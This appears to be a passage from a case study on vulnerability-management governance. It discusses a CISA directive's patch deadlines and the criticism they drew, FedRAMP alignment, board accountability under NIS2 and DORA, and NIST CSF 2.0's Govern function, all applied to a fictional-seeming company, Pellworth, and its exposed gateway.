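For a publicly exposed server, a 14-day deadline implies that CISA thought an attacker could neither automate the attack nor take total control. The first judgement is easier to understand than the second, because an attacker needs an administrator's credential in a default setup. But an attacker who succeeds can run any code, which Networks Asia warns could expose the machine as well as the keys.

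Agencies must follow the full table from 7 December 2026, although CISA had already been setting deadlines for individual flaws under the directive. According to Inside Privacy, the directive also requires each agency to define clear roles and responsibilities in its policy for handling flaws. Each agency decides who fills those roles.

An owner who works only office hours couldn't keep the pace that CISA's guidance recommends. An agency should work out whether a flaw belongs in the most urgent group within two hours of it entering the catalog. It should collect evidence and install critical updates within a day, and have a report within three days on whether anyone broke in.

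Critics doubt that agencies can meet these deadlines. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero, who used to head CISA's KEV section, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

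CISA's best reply is that few flaws need such speed. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But this is only one agency, and one with many public AI servers could have a much higher share of three-day flaws.

The directive doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts and may add its requirements to them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services sold to the government, will require providers to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026. After a grace period ending on 7 March 2027, it will revoke the certification of services that don't comply.

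None of this binds Pellworth, but CISA recommends the method to other organisations. Pellworth could use the table to decide in advance which updates are urgent enough to wake someone.

### Directors' duties under NIS2 and DORA

Two EU laws place responsibility with an organisation's top management. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, applies to "essential" and "important" organisations in fields such as energy, health and digital services. Because it is a directive, member states must put it into national law.

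Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (European Union) requires each member state to make the management bodies of these organisations approve and oversee cybersecurity measures. Member states must also make it possible to hold those bodies liable if the organisation breaks its risk-management duties, and members of those bodies must have training. National rules on the liability of public institutions and officials still apply.

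NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations. Whether it covers Pellworth would depend on its size, where it does business and whether its online software counts as a cloud service. If it does, the head of platform can still own the gateway, but the directors can't defend themselves by saying that security was her job.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), is stricter but covers a narrower group, mainly banks, insurers and other financial firms. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state.

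The main rule, in Advisera's *Article 5*, is that a financial firm's management body must define, approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for managing technology risk, and that it bears "the ultimate responsibility" for that risk. The European University Institute's commentary *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* describes this as a deep change, because it makes technology failures a matter of corporate governance, but not an entirely new duty.

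Suppose a bank runs the same gateway as Pellworth. Its directors can leave installing updates and handling the master key to others, but they have to make sure that someone does this work, that someone else checks it, and that they hear about serious problems. If the accountable owner tells them that she can't disconnect the gateway at night and they do nothing, they will struggle to show that they oversaw the risk.

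Under DORA, authorities may also penalise individual members of the management body who are responsible for a breach (Few-Wiegratz, 2026, *DORA Management Body Requirements*). Each country's law sets the conditions, so the same failure could have different personal consequences in different member states.

### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in February 2024, describes results that an organisation should achieve but does not prescribe how to achieve them. The framework is voluntary for private companies such as Pellworth, but a 2017 executive order requires US federal agencies to use it.

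Version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework added a function called Govern, which has a category for roles, responsibilities and authorities. Under this category, leaders are accountable for cybersecurity risk. The organisation has to define and enforce people's roles and authority, provide enough resources, and include security in its personnel practices. The framework doesn't require a RACI chart or one accountable person for each server.

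Pairing roles with authority and resources addresses the problem Pellworth had on Friday night. Before making the head of platform accountable for the gateway, a company that followed this part of the framework would have asked whether she had access to the firewall and the provider accounts.

The provision on personnel practices would help with the forgotten Langflow demonstration. When the developer resigned, her manager could have asked which servers and keys she looked after, and shut down the demonstration or given it a new owner before her last day.
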